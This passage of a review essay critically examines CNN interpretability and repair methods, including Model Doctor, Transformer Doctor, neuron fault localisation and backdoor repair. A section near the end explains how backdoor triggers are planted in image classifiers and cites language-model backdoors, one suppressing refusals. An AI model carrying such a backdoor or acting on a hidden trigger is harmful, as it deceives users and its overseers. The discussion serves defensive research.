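In the example, the early steps have a gradient of 1 and together contribute 1, and the later steps contribute nothing. A channel's contribution is the sum over all cells of its feature map. The contributions of all channels in a layer add up to the difference in logit between the photograph and the baseline, apart from the error due to using only ten steps.

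Melander and colleagues calculated channel contributions throughout a ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured sparsity on a scale from 0, where all channels contribute equally, to 1, where only one contributes. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer and became sparser with depth. The researchers take this as a sign that only a small subset of channels matters for each decision.

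However, as with Feng and colleagues' diagrams, random weights alone could produce some of this sparsity. Some large activations would be multiplied by tiny weights, making the products more uneven than the activations. The sparsity measure depends on the ratio of the average size to the root-mean-square size, and random weights alone would lower this ratio by about 20% in a large layer. To show that training increased the sparsity, we would have to compare the contributions with those from shuffled weights.

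In early layers, channels whose contributions strongly raised the logit at some positions in the image also tended to lower it strongly at others. These positive and negative effects were less correlated in later layers, so a single number per kernel leaves out more information in early layers than in later ones.

### Removing channels by contribution

Melander and colleagues then looked for channels that act together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. The training didn't use class labels, but the modes matched classes better than single channels did.

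For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the most weight in that mode. In one example, they removed 2% of the channels (about 20 in a layer of 1,024), chosen from the two modes that best matched the "black widow" spider class. Accuracy on black widows dropped sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected.

Across the classes they sampled, choosing channels by contribution disabled a class with fewer removals than choosing them by activation. The method also worked much better from the seventh of the network's 16 blocks onwards. They fitted the modes and tested the removals on the same validation images. This is less worrying than in the AlexNet experiment because the channels weren't chosen for the damage their removal caused, but separate test images would still be better.

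When they instead kept only the selected channels, the resulting networks could accurately classify only the target class. This result is harder to interpret, because accuracy on a class is measured only on that class's images. A network that labelled every image "black widow" would score 100% on that class and zero on all the others. The two-way ski resort test rules out this explanation, since a network that always gave the same answer would score only 50%.

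### Large weights and information elsewhere

In a pooled linear head, the correlation index is the size of a weight, so it matters whether large weights are the important ones. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual weights of CNNs by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by only about 25%, compared with the 10% expected from unrelated rankings.

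Chen and colleagues also removed groups of weights and retrained the networks. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, removing the top 10% caused lasting damage, which they traced to a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. These results are a reason not to treat a weight's size as a measure of its importance, but they bear only partly on the claim about kernels, because a kernel contains many weights and the ranking used overall accuracy instead of accuracy on each class. Chen and colleagues also caution that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the ranking is noisy, which could by itself reduce the overlap.

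Other work suggests that information about a class is spread much more widely than the ablations imply. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) removed 90% of the final channels of ConvNeXt-Base, a modern CNN, and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. With 98% of the channels removed, leaving about 21, accuracy was still 82.2% when Shu's method selected which channels to keep and 80.7% when they were chosen at random.

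The information about each class must extend beyond a few kernels of its own, since otherwise 21 random channels would miss most of the 100 classes. But the new classifier could learn to use whatever remained, whereas the networks in the ablation experiments kept their old weights. A trained network can therefore rely on a few kernels for a class even though many others carry enough information to recognise it.

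Shu also turned individual channels into pictures by tracing their activations back to the pixels. Most pictures showed the whole scene, including the background. Combining only the channels with positive weights for a class, or only those with negative weights, also gave the whole scene. When Shu added the two combinations, much of the shared content cancelled and the object stood out. The correlation index would miss this cancellation because it drops the signs. The pictures are weaker evidence about what a single kernel encodes, because the tracing passes through all the earlier layers and Shu trained the tracing's corrections to reproduce the input image.

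Research on making a network forget a class also shows that a network can contain information it does not use. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) weakened the channels in the last block of a ResNet-18 that responded most to images of one class, repeating this for up to 20 rounds. Accuracy on that class fell to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed within 1.15 points of a network retrained without that class. However, the features that feed the final layer still contained information about the "forgotten" class. When Muizz and colleagues selected only a small share of channels, one round was not enough and later rounds mostly reached new channels, so the class depended on more than the few most responsive channels in that network.

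### How few, and how specific?

It is reasonable to say that a class rests on few kernels in late layers. Removing 20 of 512 units (about 4%) brought accuracy on the average scene class close to chance, and removing 2% seriously impaired recognition of black widows. The evidence is much weaker for early and middle layers, where the most selective kernels matter less than randomly chosen ones and removing channels by contribution is less effective. Even in late layers, removing a few kernels can disable a class, but many others may still carry information about it.

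When there are many classes, they must share important kernels. If each of the 365 scene classes has 20 important units in a layer of 512, the average unit is important to about 14 classes (365 × 20 / 512). With 1,000 classes and 2% of the channels each, the average is 20 classes per channel. Feng and colleagues' diagrams use CIFAR-10, where exclusive kernels are easiest to achieve because ten classes with 20 kernels each would need only 200 of 512. In larger problems, important kernels are "specific" to a class only in the weaker sense that removing them damages that class far more than the average class.

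The choice of measure also matters. Selectivity often fails to identify the class that a kernel matters to most, and large weights are only loosely related to importance. The best evidence that a class rests on few kernels comes from removing kernels and scoring each class separately. Zhou and colleagues chose their groups of kernels by the damage that removing them caused, and Melander and colleagues chose theirs by contribution. Their results make it more plausible that a class depends on few kernels in late layers, but they do not show that the correlation index finds the right ones.

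## Can departure from a class's usual kernels explain and correct a misclassification?

Feng and colleagues diagnose errors by comparing the kernels a network relies on to classify an image with those it normally uses for the predicted class. If the network labels a horse "dog" by relying on kernels it doesn't usually use for "dog", they treat that reliance as a possible cause of the mistake. When they retrain the network to suppress such reliance, its accuracy goes up.

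### From an unusual pattern to a cause

*Model Doctor* does not take a single misclassified image, identify its unusual kernels and show that they produced the wrong answer. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) gives an example of the same kind of inference, using a network whose nodes are either on (1) or off (0). The five most important nodes are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 for correctly classified photographs of a Bewick's wren, but 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 for one misclassified photograph, so four of the five differ.

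If a network computes its answer from a set of nodes, two images can only get different answers if some of those nodes differ, so finding a difference does not by itself explain the error. To find out whether it does, we would need to know how often correctly classified wrens depart just as much from the class's usual pattern, and whether resetting the four nodes corrects the answer.

An unusual pattern can also be harmless. A dog photographed from behind might activate different kernels from a dog facing the camera, and those kernels might be the right ones for that view. Feng and colleagues suggest that hard images may correlate with kernels differently than normal images do. If so, suppressing the unusual kernels could remove evidence the network needs to classify hard images.

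And as shown earlier, with a pooled linear head and logits every image has the same profile, so there is no departure to find.

### The two penalties

The repair starts from a trained network and adds two terms to the loss. Let G(k, c) be the index of kernel k for class c on the current training image, summed over ten noisy copies of the feature map. The channel penalty is:

channel penalty = Σ G(k, predicted class) over kernels whose usual index is below v + Σ G(k, runner-up class) over all kernels

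The threshold v separates a class's usual kernels from the rest, but Feng and colleagues don't give its value. The first sum discourages the predicted class from depending on kernels it doesn't normally use. The second discourages the class with the next-highest score from depending on any kernel.

When the network classifies an image correctly, the second-ranked class is wrong, so weakening it makes sense. But if the network labels a horse "dog" and ranks "horse" second, the formula as written penalises the correct class. This is probably rare on training images, because a trained network classifies most of them correctly.

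The spatial penalty requires someone to outline the object by hand:

spatial penalty = Σ |gradient of the predicted class's score| over all background cells, kernels and noisy copies

Feng and colleagues annotated 20 low-confidence images per class, and rough outlines were enough. They left a margin around each object so that the penalty would not apply to its edges. By default, the channel penalty applies to the last convolutional layer and the spatial penalty to the last two.

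### Accuracy on seven datasets

Feng and colleagues repaired 16 networks on seven datasets, averaging each result over three runs. For mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they repeated the experiment on ten random sets of ten classes, and the supplement adds results for all 100 classes. The table gives the smallest and largest change among the 16 networks, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Image width (pixels) | Channel penalty only | Spatial penalty only | Both |
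|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 28 | 0 to 0.19 | −2.83 to −0.70 | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 28 | 0 to 1.45 | −3.70 to 1.29 | not tested |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32 | 0.01 to 0.13 | −2.30 to −0.73 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.31 to 1.37 | −4.67 to −1.09 | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 0.39 to 2.75 | −7.92 to −3.23 | not tested |
| STL-10 | 96 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.31 to 0.96 |
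| mini-ImageNet, 10 classes | 224 | 1.82 to 5.50 | 1.95 to 5.58 | 2.19 to 5.92 |
| mini-ImageNet, 100 classes | 224 | 2.60 to 4.89 | 2.19 to 5.27 | 3.24 to 5.42 |

The abstract of *Model Doctor* reports an improvement of 1% to 5%, which fairly describes the results on mini-ImageNet but not on the other datasets. Only 28 of the 112 combinations of network and dataset gained at least one point, and 16 of those were on mini-ImageNet. This count uses the results with both penalties for STL-10 and ten-class mini-ImageNet, and with the channel penalty for the five small-image datasets. No network gained a full point on MNIST, SVHN or STL-10.

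On the five datasets with small images, the spatial penalty lowered accuracy in 79 of 80 cases. Feng and colleagues explain that each cell in a late feature map covers a large part of a small image and mixes object with background, so penalising "background" cells also suppresses the object. They attribute the small gains on STL-10 to objects that nearly fill the frame.

They tested the design choices on VGG-16 with ten classes of mini-ImageNet, where the original accuracy was 83%. Both penalties helped more in deeper layers. This fits the ablation evidence that classes depend on few kernels mainly in late layers. But a penalty unrelated to the diagnosis might also do less harm in deeper layers, because fewer layers follow that would have to adapt to the change.

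Annotating more images helped the spatial penalty, although with diminishing returns. The gain was 3.22 points with 100 annotated images, 5.58 with 200, 7.53 with 600 and 8.03 with 1,000. The margin around the object mattered even more:

| Margin (pixels) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | −7.48 | +0.43 | +3.45 | +4.23 | +5.58 | +4.07 |

This 13-point range suggests that the position of the spatial penalty matters. But a wider margin also leaves fewer background cells to penalise, which weakens the overall penalty. A random mask of the same size would separate the effect of position from that of strength.

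### What the penalties do at a pooled linear head

Here, with logits, each index is just the size of a final-layer weight. If n is the predicted class and s the runner-up, the formula becomes:

channel penalty = 10 · (Σ |w_nk| over kernels whose original |w_nk| was below v + Σ |w_sk| over all kernels)

This is a form of L1 penalty, a standard technique that pushes weights towards zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values. It shrinks the predicted class's small weights and all of the runner-up's weights. Over a training set, most classes are the runner-up for some images, so the penalty shrinks weights throughout the final layer, most strongly for classes that are often runners-up.

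In the earlier four-kernel example, the weights were 2.0, 0.1, −1.5 and 0 for "dog" and 2.0, −0.4, 0.5 and 3.0 for "horse". Suppose the network predicts "dog", "horse" comes second and v is 0.5. The "dog" part of the penalty is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the "horse" part is 10 × 5.9 = 59. Nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from the runner-up's weights rather than from the supposedly unusual kernels. The penalty also pushes the weight of −0.4 towards zero, which removes evidence against "horse".

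The total loss in *Model Doctor* is the classification loss plus the penalties, with no coefficient to balance them. If the network gives a dog photograph a 90% probability of being "dog", the classification loss is about 0.1, compared with a penalty of 60. The experiments presumably scaled the penalty down.

In this case the penalty depends only on the final layer's weights, so it does not directly change any convolution kernel. The kernels change only because the usual classification loss keeps training them while the final layer changes. The penalty also makes small weights smaller, so a sparsity diagram drawn after the repair would look cleaner whether or not the diagnosis was right.

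At the last layer, the spatial penalty has a similar form. Every cell of map k has the same gradient, w_nk/HW, so if a share f of the cells is background:

spatial penalty = 10 · f · Σ |w_nk| over all kernels

This term depends only on the background's size, not its position, so the network can't learn from it to ignore a particular patch of grass. By default, the penalty also applies to the previous layer, where gradients vary with position, so the full spatial penalty can still steer the network away from the background.

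If the score is a probability and only two classes are plausible, the index falls as confidence rises. The network can then reduce the penalty by becoming more confident in its highest-scoring class, even if that class is wrong.

AlexNet and VGG-16 lack a pooled linear head, so in these networks the channel penalty does not simplify to a penalty on individual weights. It still makes the selected scores less sensitive to the feature maps, which could reduce overfitting in any network.

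### Do the gains support the diagnosis?

Most of the gains on CIFAR-10 are probably too large to be chance. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from five random starting points and found a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.08 points. The gains of a few hundredths of a point on MNIST and SVHN are much less certain, because Feng and colleagues don't report how much their runs varied.

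Even a real gain in accuracy may not come from correcting the diagnosed cause of the errors. Feng and colleagues interpret the larger improvement in low-accuracy classes as a sign that the diagnosis is accurate, but any method that corrects a fixed share of errors would produce this pattern. If it corrected a fifth of them, a class with 70% accuracy would gain 6 points and a class with 95% would gain 1.

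They also show heat maps in which repaired networks respond less to the background. This is unsurprising for the spatial penalty, which directly minimises the gradients that such maps display. Better maps don't guarantee better classification. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) trained four models on medical images with annotated regions. The heat maps matched the annotations substantially better in all four, but two overall measures of classification quality rose in only three models and fell slightly in the other.

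To attribute the gains to the diagnosis, we would need at least three comparisons that appear in neither *Model Doctor* nor its supplement:

- **Equal extra training.** The repaired network gets additional training, and an unrepaired copy should get the same amount without the penalties.
- **An ordinary weight penalty.** Since the channel penalty can be an L1 penalty in disguise, a plain one of tuned strength might do as well.
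- **Randomly chosen kernels.** If penalising the same number of random kernels works equally well, the class profile contributes nothing.

Feng and colleagues state that all their classifiers had reached optimal performance under the original settings, which partly addresses the concern that extra training produced the gain. However, Pasichnyk's ResNet-18 reached 95.49% on CIFAR-10 with a standard training recipe, while Feng and colleagues' larger ResNet-50 reached 94.85% before the repair and 95.39% after it. The comparison is rough because Pasichnyk adapted the network to small images and reported each run's best test accuracy, but it suggests that better training settings alone could have produced a similar gain.

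The results on ten-class mini-ImageNet raise a similar doubt. Averaged over the 16 networks, the channel penalty alone gained 3.42 points, the spatial penalty alone gained 3.37, and both together gained 3.62. If the two penalties repaired separate defects, the combined gain should have been closer to the sum. Perhaps both reduce the same reliance on the background, but a general effect such as less overfitting would produce the same overlap. The networks trained on fewer than 5,000 images, so such an effect could have been large.

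#### A repair that failed the comparison

Pasichnyk's work shows why such comparisons matter. An earlier version of the paper claimed that gradients on misclassified images reveal which layers need repair. Pasichnyk divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers, measured the gradients on its 452 misclassified CIFAR-10 test images, and retrained the three groups with the largest gradients. This corrected 55 errors but introduced 49 new ones. The method selected the same three groups in a network trained with a different optimiser, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

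Pasichnyk then retrained every set of three groups, 35 in all, on a second network with 453 errors. The results ranged from 18 fewer errors to 20 more. The diagnosed set ranked 11th, with 7 fewer errors. A random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time, so Pasichnyk withdrew the claim.

The gradients were somewhat informative. Sets that included the top-ranked group corrected 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4, and retraining low-ranked groups did the most harm. But these differences are tiny, as even the best and worst sets changed accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The experiment also tested whole layers instead of kernels, so it doesn't refute *Model Doctor*. It shows that a repair can improve a network, and its diagnosis can be reproducible, even when ten other choices would have worked better.

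#### Right regions and random regions

The closest comparison for the spatial penalty comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about images. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied two methods that train a model's gradients to favour the image regions that people consider relevant. The methods raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%, and to 48.1% and 49.1% when random regions were used instead.

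Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gains came from reducing the model's tendency to answer from the question alone, a tendency the test set was designed to penalize. Image classifiers receive no question, so the result may not apply to them.

In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), image classifiers did better when trained with object masks than without them, and masks learned for the task worked better than two fixed kinds. This suggests that the choice of region matters, although none of the comparisons used random masks.

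### Later versions from the same group

No independent replication of *Model Doctor*'s accuracy gains appears to have been published, and the main follow-ups come from the same group at Zhejiang University. Feng and colleagues had hoped to extend the method to other tasks, including segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) state in *Model Doctor for Diagnosing and Treating Segmentation Error* that the original method cannot be applied to segmentation because segmentation networks are built differently.

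Jia and colleagues kept the earlier method's name and the general idea of repairing a trained network, but did not use unusual kernels to diagnose errors. They replaced the kernel penalties with one term that pulls deep features towards the centre of their class and another that preserves detail at object boundaries. The overlap between predicted and true regions improved by 0.6 to 1.6 points across five networks and two datasets.

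*Transformer Doctor* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) stayed closer to the original. In each block of a vision transformer, an attention step lets tokens (lists of numbers that represent image patches) collect information from one another, and a feed-forward step passes each token through a layer of hidden units. *Transformer Doctor* again built class profiles from confidently classified images and penalised units outside the profile. It also used hand-marked objects to discourage attention to the background. By default, it applied these penalties to the last block.

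The new measure of a hidden unit's importance has the form:

importance = activation × (gradient of the true class's probability, or 0 if the gradient is negative)

Unlike the correlation index, the importance measure depends on the activation and excludes units that lower the class's probability. The penalty is the summed importance of all units whose average importance for the true class is below a threshold. It no longer includes the runner-up term, so it doesn't penalise the true class when that class comes second. Both penalties now have coefficients.

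Hu and colleagues tested seven transformers. With all applicable penalties, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 to 3.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 to 2.4 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, six of the models gained 2.7 to 4.1 points. For the seventh, BeiT-Tiny, the paper reports a gain of 3.12 points, but the before and after accuracies it lists differ by only 1.52 points.

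Unlike *Model Doctor*, *Transformer Doctor* includes a control for extra training, in which each model trained for the same number of additional epochs without penalties. Accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less in 34 of 35 cases, and in the other the printed accuracy and the printed change disagree. Extra training therefore doesn't explain the gains in *Transformer Doctor*, which makes it a less likely explanation for those in *Model Doctor* too, although the networks and training settings were different.

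Accuracy at different thresholds also gives indirect evidence that sparing a class's usual units works better than penalising almost all units. A small transformer had 78.8% accuracy on the ten-class subset. A threshold of 0.2 raised this to 80.4%, while thresholds of 0.4 and above, which penalise many more units, lowered it to between 77.8% and 78.6%.

But a higher threshold also makes the penalty stronger overall, and Hu and colleagues didn't try random sets of units. They also report the highest test accuracy reached during training for these comparisons, which favours lucky fluctuations. If they used ImageNet's standard 50 validation images per class, the 1.6-point gain is 8 more images classified correctly out of 500.

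Hu and colleagues also took low-confidence test images and replaced the activations of a late block's hidden units with the average pattern from confident images of the same class. Accuracy rose considerably, but the same replacement in early blocks didn't help. They see this as confirmation that late blocks had combined the wrong information. However, the replacement pattern contains information about the correct class. Overwriting the late features of a dog photograph with those of a typical dog makes the network more likely to classify it as a dog, whatever had gone wrong before.

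In a similar experiment, replacing the network's attention weights with hand-marked outlines of the object also improved accuracy in late blocks. This is better evidence because an outline shows where the object is without directly supplying its class features. The result suggests that attention to the background caused some of the errors, but it doesn't test the claim about unusual kernels.

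## Can ranking suspicious neurons find a fault whose place is known?

Feng et al. and their successors judged their diagnoses mainly by whether accuracy rose after the repair. A stricter test is to damage a network in a known place and check whether a method finds the damage. This test suits methods that rank neurons by how suspicious they look, as programmers rank lines of code when they search for a bug. In this work, "neuron" can mean a unit in a fully connected layer, a kernel, or a single cell of a feature map.

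### Counting failures and passes

In spectrum-based fault localisation, a programmer runs many tests on a program and records which lines of code each test executes. A line that runs in most failed tests but few successful ones is suspicious. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this idea to neural networks. Each test is an image, a wrong prediction is a failure, and a neuron counts as active if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold.

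Suppose a network mislabels 50 of 1,000 images, and one of its neurons has these counts:

| | Wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 40 | 100 |
| Neuron inactive | 10 | 850 |

The Tarantula formula uses two rates. The neuron is active in a share f of the failures, here 40/50 = 0.8, and in a share p of the passes, here 100/950 ≈ 0.105:

Tarantula = f / (f + p) = 0.8 / 0.905 ≈ 0.88

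The Ochiai formula uses the counts:

Ochiai = active failures / √(all failures × all images with the neuron active) = 40 / √(50 × 140) ≈ 0.48

A Tarantula score of 0.5 means the neuron is active in the same proportion of failures as of passes. The Ochiai score is much lower because it also depends on the share of the neuron's activations that coincide with failures, which here is only 40 of 140.

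The two formulas can rank neurons in opposite orders. A neuron that is active in 5 of the 50 failures and 1 of the 950 passes scores 0.99 on Tarantula and 0.29 on Ochiai, so it ranks above the neuron in the table on Tarantula and below it on Ochiai. Eniser and colleagues also used a third formula, D*, which cubes the number of failures in which the neuron is active, then divides by the number of passes in which it is active plus the number of failures in which it is inactive. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, D*, unlike Tarantula, placed most of the suspicious neurons in the early layers.

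The analogy with software is imperfect because a neuron can cause a failure by staying inactive when it should respond, whereas a line of code that doesn't run usually can't. If damage to a kernel sets its whole feature map to zero, the kernel is never active during a failure, so none of these formulas can flag it.

### Why healthy neurons can score highly

Suppose the test set contains 140 cats, and the neuron in the table activates on every cat and no other image. The network mislabels 40 of the cats because small pictures of cats look like dogs, but it mislabels only 10 of the other 860 images. The neuron would then have the counts in the table and score 0.88 on Tarantula, even if it caused none of the errors and was the main reason the network recognised the other 100 cats.

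Eniser and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing each class separately. Among the cats alone, the neuron is active in every failure and every pass, so its Tarantula score falls to a neutral 0.5, but its Ochiai score rises to 0.53. A neuron active on a random half of the cats would have an Ochiai score of about 0.38, although neither neuron's activity helps predict which cats the network gets wrong.

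A class can also contain hard groups of images. If 30 of the cats face away from the camera and the network mislabels 24 of those, a neuron that responds to the backs of cats is active in 24 of the 40 failures and only 6 of the 100 passes. Its Tarantula score is 0.91, even within the class. The counts can't distinguish a defective neuron from one that correctly detects a difficult view, because both are active when the network fails.

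### Testing a ranking without a known fault

Eniser and colleagues tested their rankings on three fully connected networks for MNIST digits and three CNNs for CIFAR-10. They didn't plant any faults. They altered correctly classified images to increase the activations of the most suspicious neurons, changing each pixel by at most 10% of its range. They then measured how many of the altered images the network still classified correctly, and compared this with the result for randomly chosen neurons.

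With ten neurons in the first MNIST network, accuracy on the altered images was 20 to 23% for the three formulas and 75% for random neurons. In the first CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 20% for Tarantula, 16% for Ochiai and 79% for random neurons. D* did worse than choosing at random, with 90%. In the third CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 88% for Ochiai, close to the 91% for random neurons.

The random neurons were spread across the layers similarly to the suspicious ones, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the gaps. But part of Tarantula's advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from larger changes to the images. Its altered images differed from the originals by about 30 to 70% more than those for random neurons, depending on the distance measure. Ochiai's altered images differed from the originals by less than those for random neurons.

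Eniser and colleagues conclude that the suspicious neurons' weights are insufficiently trained, but their experiment shows only that these neurons strongly influence the answer. If a network often mistakes cats for dogs, a neuron that responds to dogs will be active in many of those failures and will therefore look suspicious. Increasing its activation on a correctly classified cat will push the answer towards "dog", even if the neuron is an excellent dog detector. Retraining only the suspicious neurons, and comparing the result with retraining others, would have tested the claim about their weights more directly.

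Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, score pathways instead of separate neurons. Activity counts, like class selectivity, ignore the weights that follow a neuron. To account for those weights, Hashemifar and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to select the neurons in each layer that contribute most to the output. They link these neurons into pathways and score the pathways with Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel.

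They also tested their rankings with synthesised images. Their best version reached a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for the earlier neuron-based method. But this rate measures how well the images make the network fail, and no one had placed a fault in the network for the test. The rate also depends heavily on how the images are made. The 96.75% came from activating a pathway's neurons one after another while keeping the earlier ones active. With a simpler procedure, the path-based method reached only 60.61%. These two figures were calculated with different formulas, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap.

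Hashemifar and colleagues point out that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, since no network is expected to classify every image correctly. Some failures may therefore involve no faulty neuron, but a ranking always puts some neuron first.

Some methods also search only part of the network. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes an earlier technique that scores only the weights connected to the last layer, to keep the search small. Such a technique can't locate a damaged kernel in an early layer, however well it ranks the weights it scores.

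### Damage in a known place

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) planted damage in known places. They studied a ResNet-18 trained to sort images into the ten classes of RIVAL10, a subset of ImageNet. They divided the network into an encoder (the convolutional layers, which turn an image into 512 numbers) and a head (the final linear layer). Their method only attributes an error to one of these two parts and doesn't rank neurons.

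The method relies on CLIP, a separate model trained on images with captions. CLIP represents both images and text as lists of numbers, so it can classify an image by finding the closest caption, such as "An image of a truck". On the 5,000 test images, CLIP was right 98.79% of the time and the ResNet-18 96.73%. Hu and colleagues fitted a linear map that translates the ResNet's 512 numbers into CLIP's representation. For each image that the ResNet gets wrong and CLIP gets right, they then proceed as follows:

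1. They translate the ResNet's features and let CLIP choose the closest caption.
2. If CLIP now gives a wrong class, the features are probably wrong, and they record an encoder error.
3. If CLIP still gives the right class, the features were probably good enough, and they record a head error.

They tested this by replacing the weights of a few neurons with random values:

| Place of the damage | Encoder errors | Head errors |
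|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in every convolutional layer | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Third residual block, part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method assigned 91% of the errors to the right part when the damage ran through the whole encoder, and 98% when it was in the head. These are good results for a choice between two parts, but the damage was extreme. CLIP classified about 4,940 of the test images correctly, and the damaged networks got roughly 95% of those wrong, which is worse than the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. So the experiment doesn't show whether the method could locate damage that leaves a network mostly working.

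The method clearly failed in the last row. The damage was in one block of layers inside the encoder, but the method assigned 72% of the errors to the head. Hu and colleagues then moved the dividing line to put the damaged block in the head, and the method assigned 90% of the errors to the head, which was now correct. The number of encoder errors fell from 1,183 to 438, so moving the line does provide some information about the fault's location. Hu and colleagues suggest that trying different dividing lines might locate a fault layer by layer, but leave this to future work.

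The failure may have happened because the damaged features still contained enough information for a different classifier, as in Shu's channel-removal experiments. If the linear map recovered this information, CLIP would give the right answer and the method would record a head error, even though the head was unchanged. A "head error" may then mean only that the head and the encoder no longer match.

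The method also has no category for errors that come from the image. When Hu and colleagues attacked every test image with PGD at a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and they classified 93.27% of the errors as encoder errors. The attack did not change the encoder's weights, although the label reasonably describes where the wrong information appears, since the attack distorts the features before they reach the head.

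The undamaged network has no known answer to check the results against. Hu and colleagues looked for concepts that might explain its errors and suggested that it has trouble with trucks when the images contain wheels or text. They based this on eight truck photographs with encoder errors, in which some comparisons between concepts held 25 to 45 percentage points more or less often than usual, a difference of two to four photographs.

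### Backdoors and the need for a clean network

A backdoor is a planted fault that leaves accuracy on ordinary images mostly intact. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small block of pixels in one corner, to some training images and labels those images as one target class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use Shapley values to locate and repair backdoors. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount that member adds, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. For a network, the members are neurons and the winnings are a class score. An exact calculation would take far too long, so Sun and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one backward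 pass.

They compute these shares for the same triggered image in a clean network and in the backdoored one:

suspicion of a neuron = |share in the backdoored network − share in the clean network|

They first average this difference over each layer to find the most affected layers, then rank the neurons within them. In a VGG-16 network with a pixel-block trigger, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores. For the repair, an evolutionary search tries many small changes to the selected neurons' weights, favouring those that weaken the backdoor and preserve accuracy on clean images.

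Unlike the developers of *Model Doctor*, Sun and colleagues compared their selection with randomly chosen neurons and with the neurons they ranked lowest. The table shows how far each repair reduced the problem:

| Problem | Top-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in VGG-13 | 99.12% | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| FGSM attacks on VGG-13 | 95.00% | 0.48% | 0.66% |
| Racial unfairness in an income predictor | 90.80% | 36.36% | 16.67% |

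In the first row, repairing the top-ranked neurons lowered the backdoor's success rate from 97.25% to under 1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.60%. The gap is far too large to be chance, so the top-ranked neurons clearly included ones the search could use to disable the backdoor. Some of the advantage may come from the neurons' depth, because a change near the output can affect the answer more directly. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the top-ranked ones would control for this.

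The method requires a clean network, which limits its practical use against backdoors. In these experiments, the clean network was the same network before the attacker's training, and anyone who still had it could use it instead of the backdoored one. Comparing the two networks' weights would also test the ranking more directly, by showing which weights the attack had changed most. Sun and colleagues instead judged the ranking by the results of the repair.

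Other research on backdoors also starts without a known location. The attacker chooses the trigger and the target class, but ordinary training adjusts weights throughout the network. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), early work on these attacks hypothesised that some parts of a network become associated with the main task and others with the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes this as the premise of defences that remove convolutional channels. If removing channels works, that supports the premise for that network, but it doesn't show whether those channels were the only ones involved. An experimenter could create a backdoor with a known location by training a few chosen kernels and freezing all other weights.

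Results from language models suggest that a deliberately planted fault need not sit in a few neurons. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports pruning experiments on models with different backdoors. One backdoor suppressed refusals, and removing parts of the model weakened it faster than the model's general ability. Another affected the sentiment of the answers. Removing half of the targeted structure lowered this backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing gives 0.25, so the backdoor's success rate and the model's advantage over guessing both fell by about two-fifths. Backdoors in CNNs may behave differently.

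### Diagnosing weakness to attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that weakness to adversarial inputs comes from a network's near-linearity. If so, there may be no faulty neuron to find, but a few neurons may still be good places to intervene.

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) represents the processing of each input as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges. It compares the graphs of clean and adversarial inputs in two ways. The first compares the size and frequency of activations. The second trains a graph neural network, a model that takes graphs as input, to tell the two groups apart, then finds which nodes and edges it relies on. DeepProv then adjusts or switches off some of these nodes or edges without changing the original network's weights.

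Repairs to a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, and in some cases switching off one neuron raised it by 20%. However, Ben Hmida and colleagues evaluate candidate repairs by their effect on this accuracy. A successful repair is useful, but the neuron may have been working normally, and switching it off could have helped by blocking a route that the attack used.

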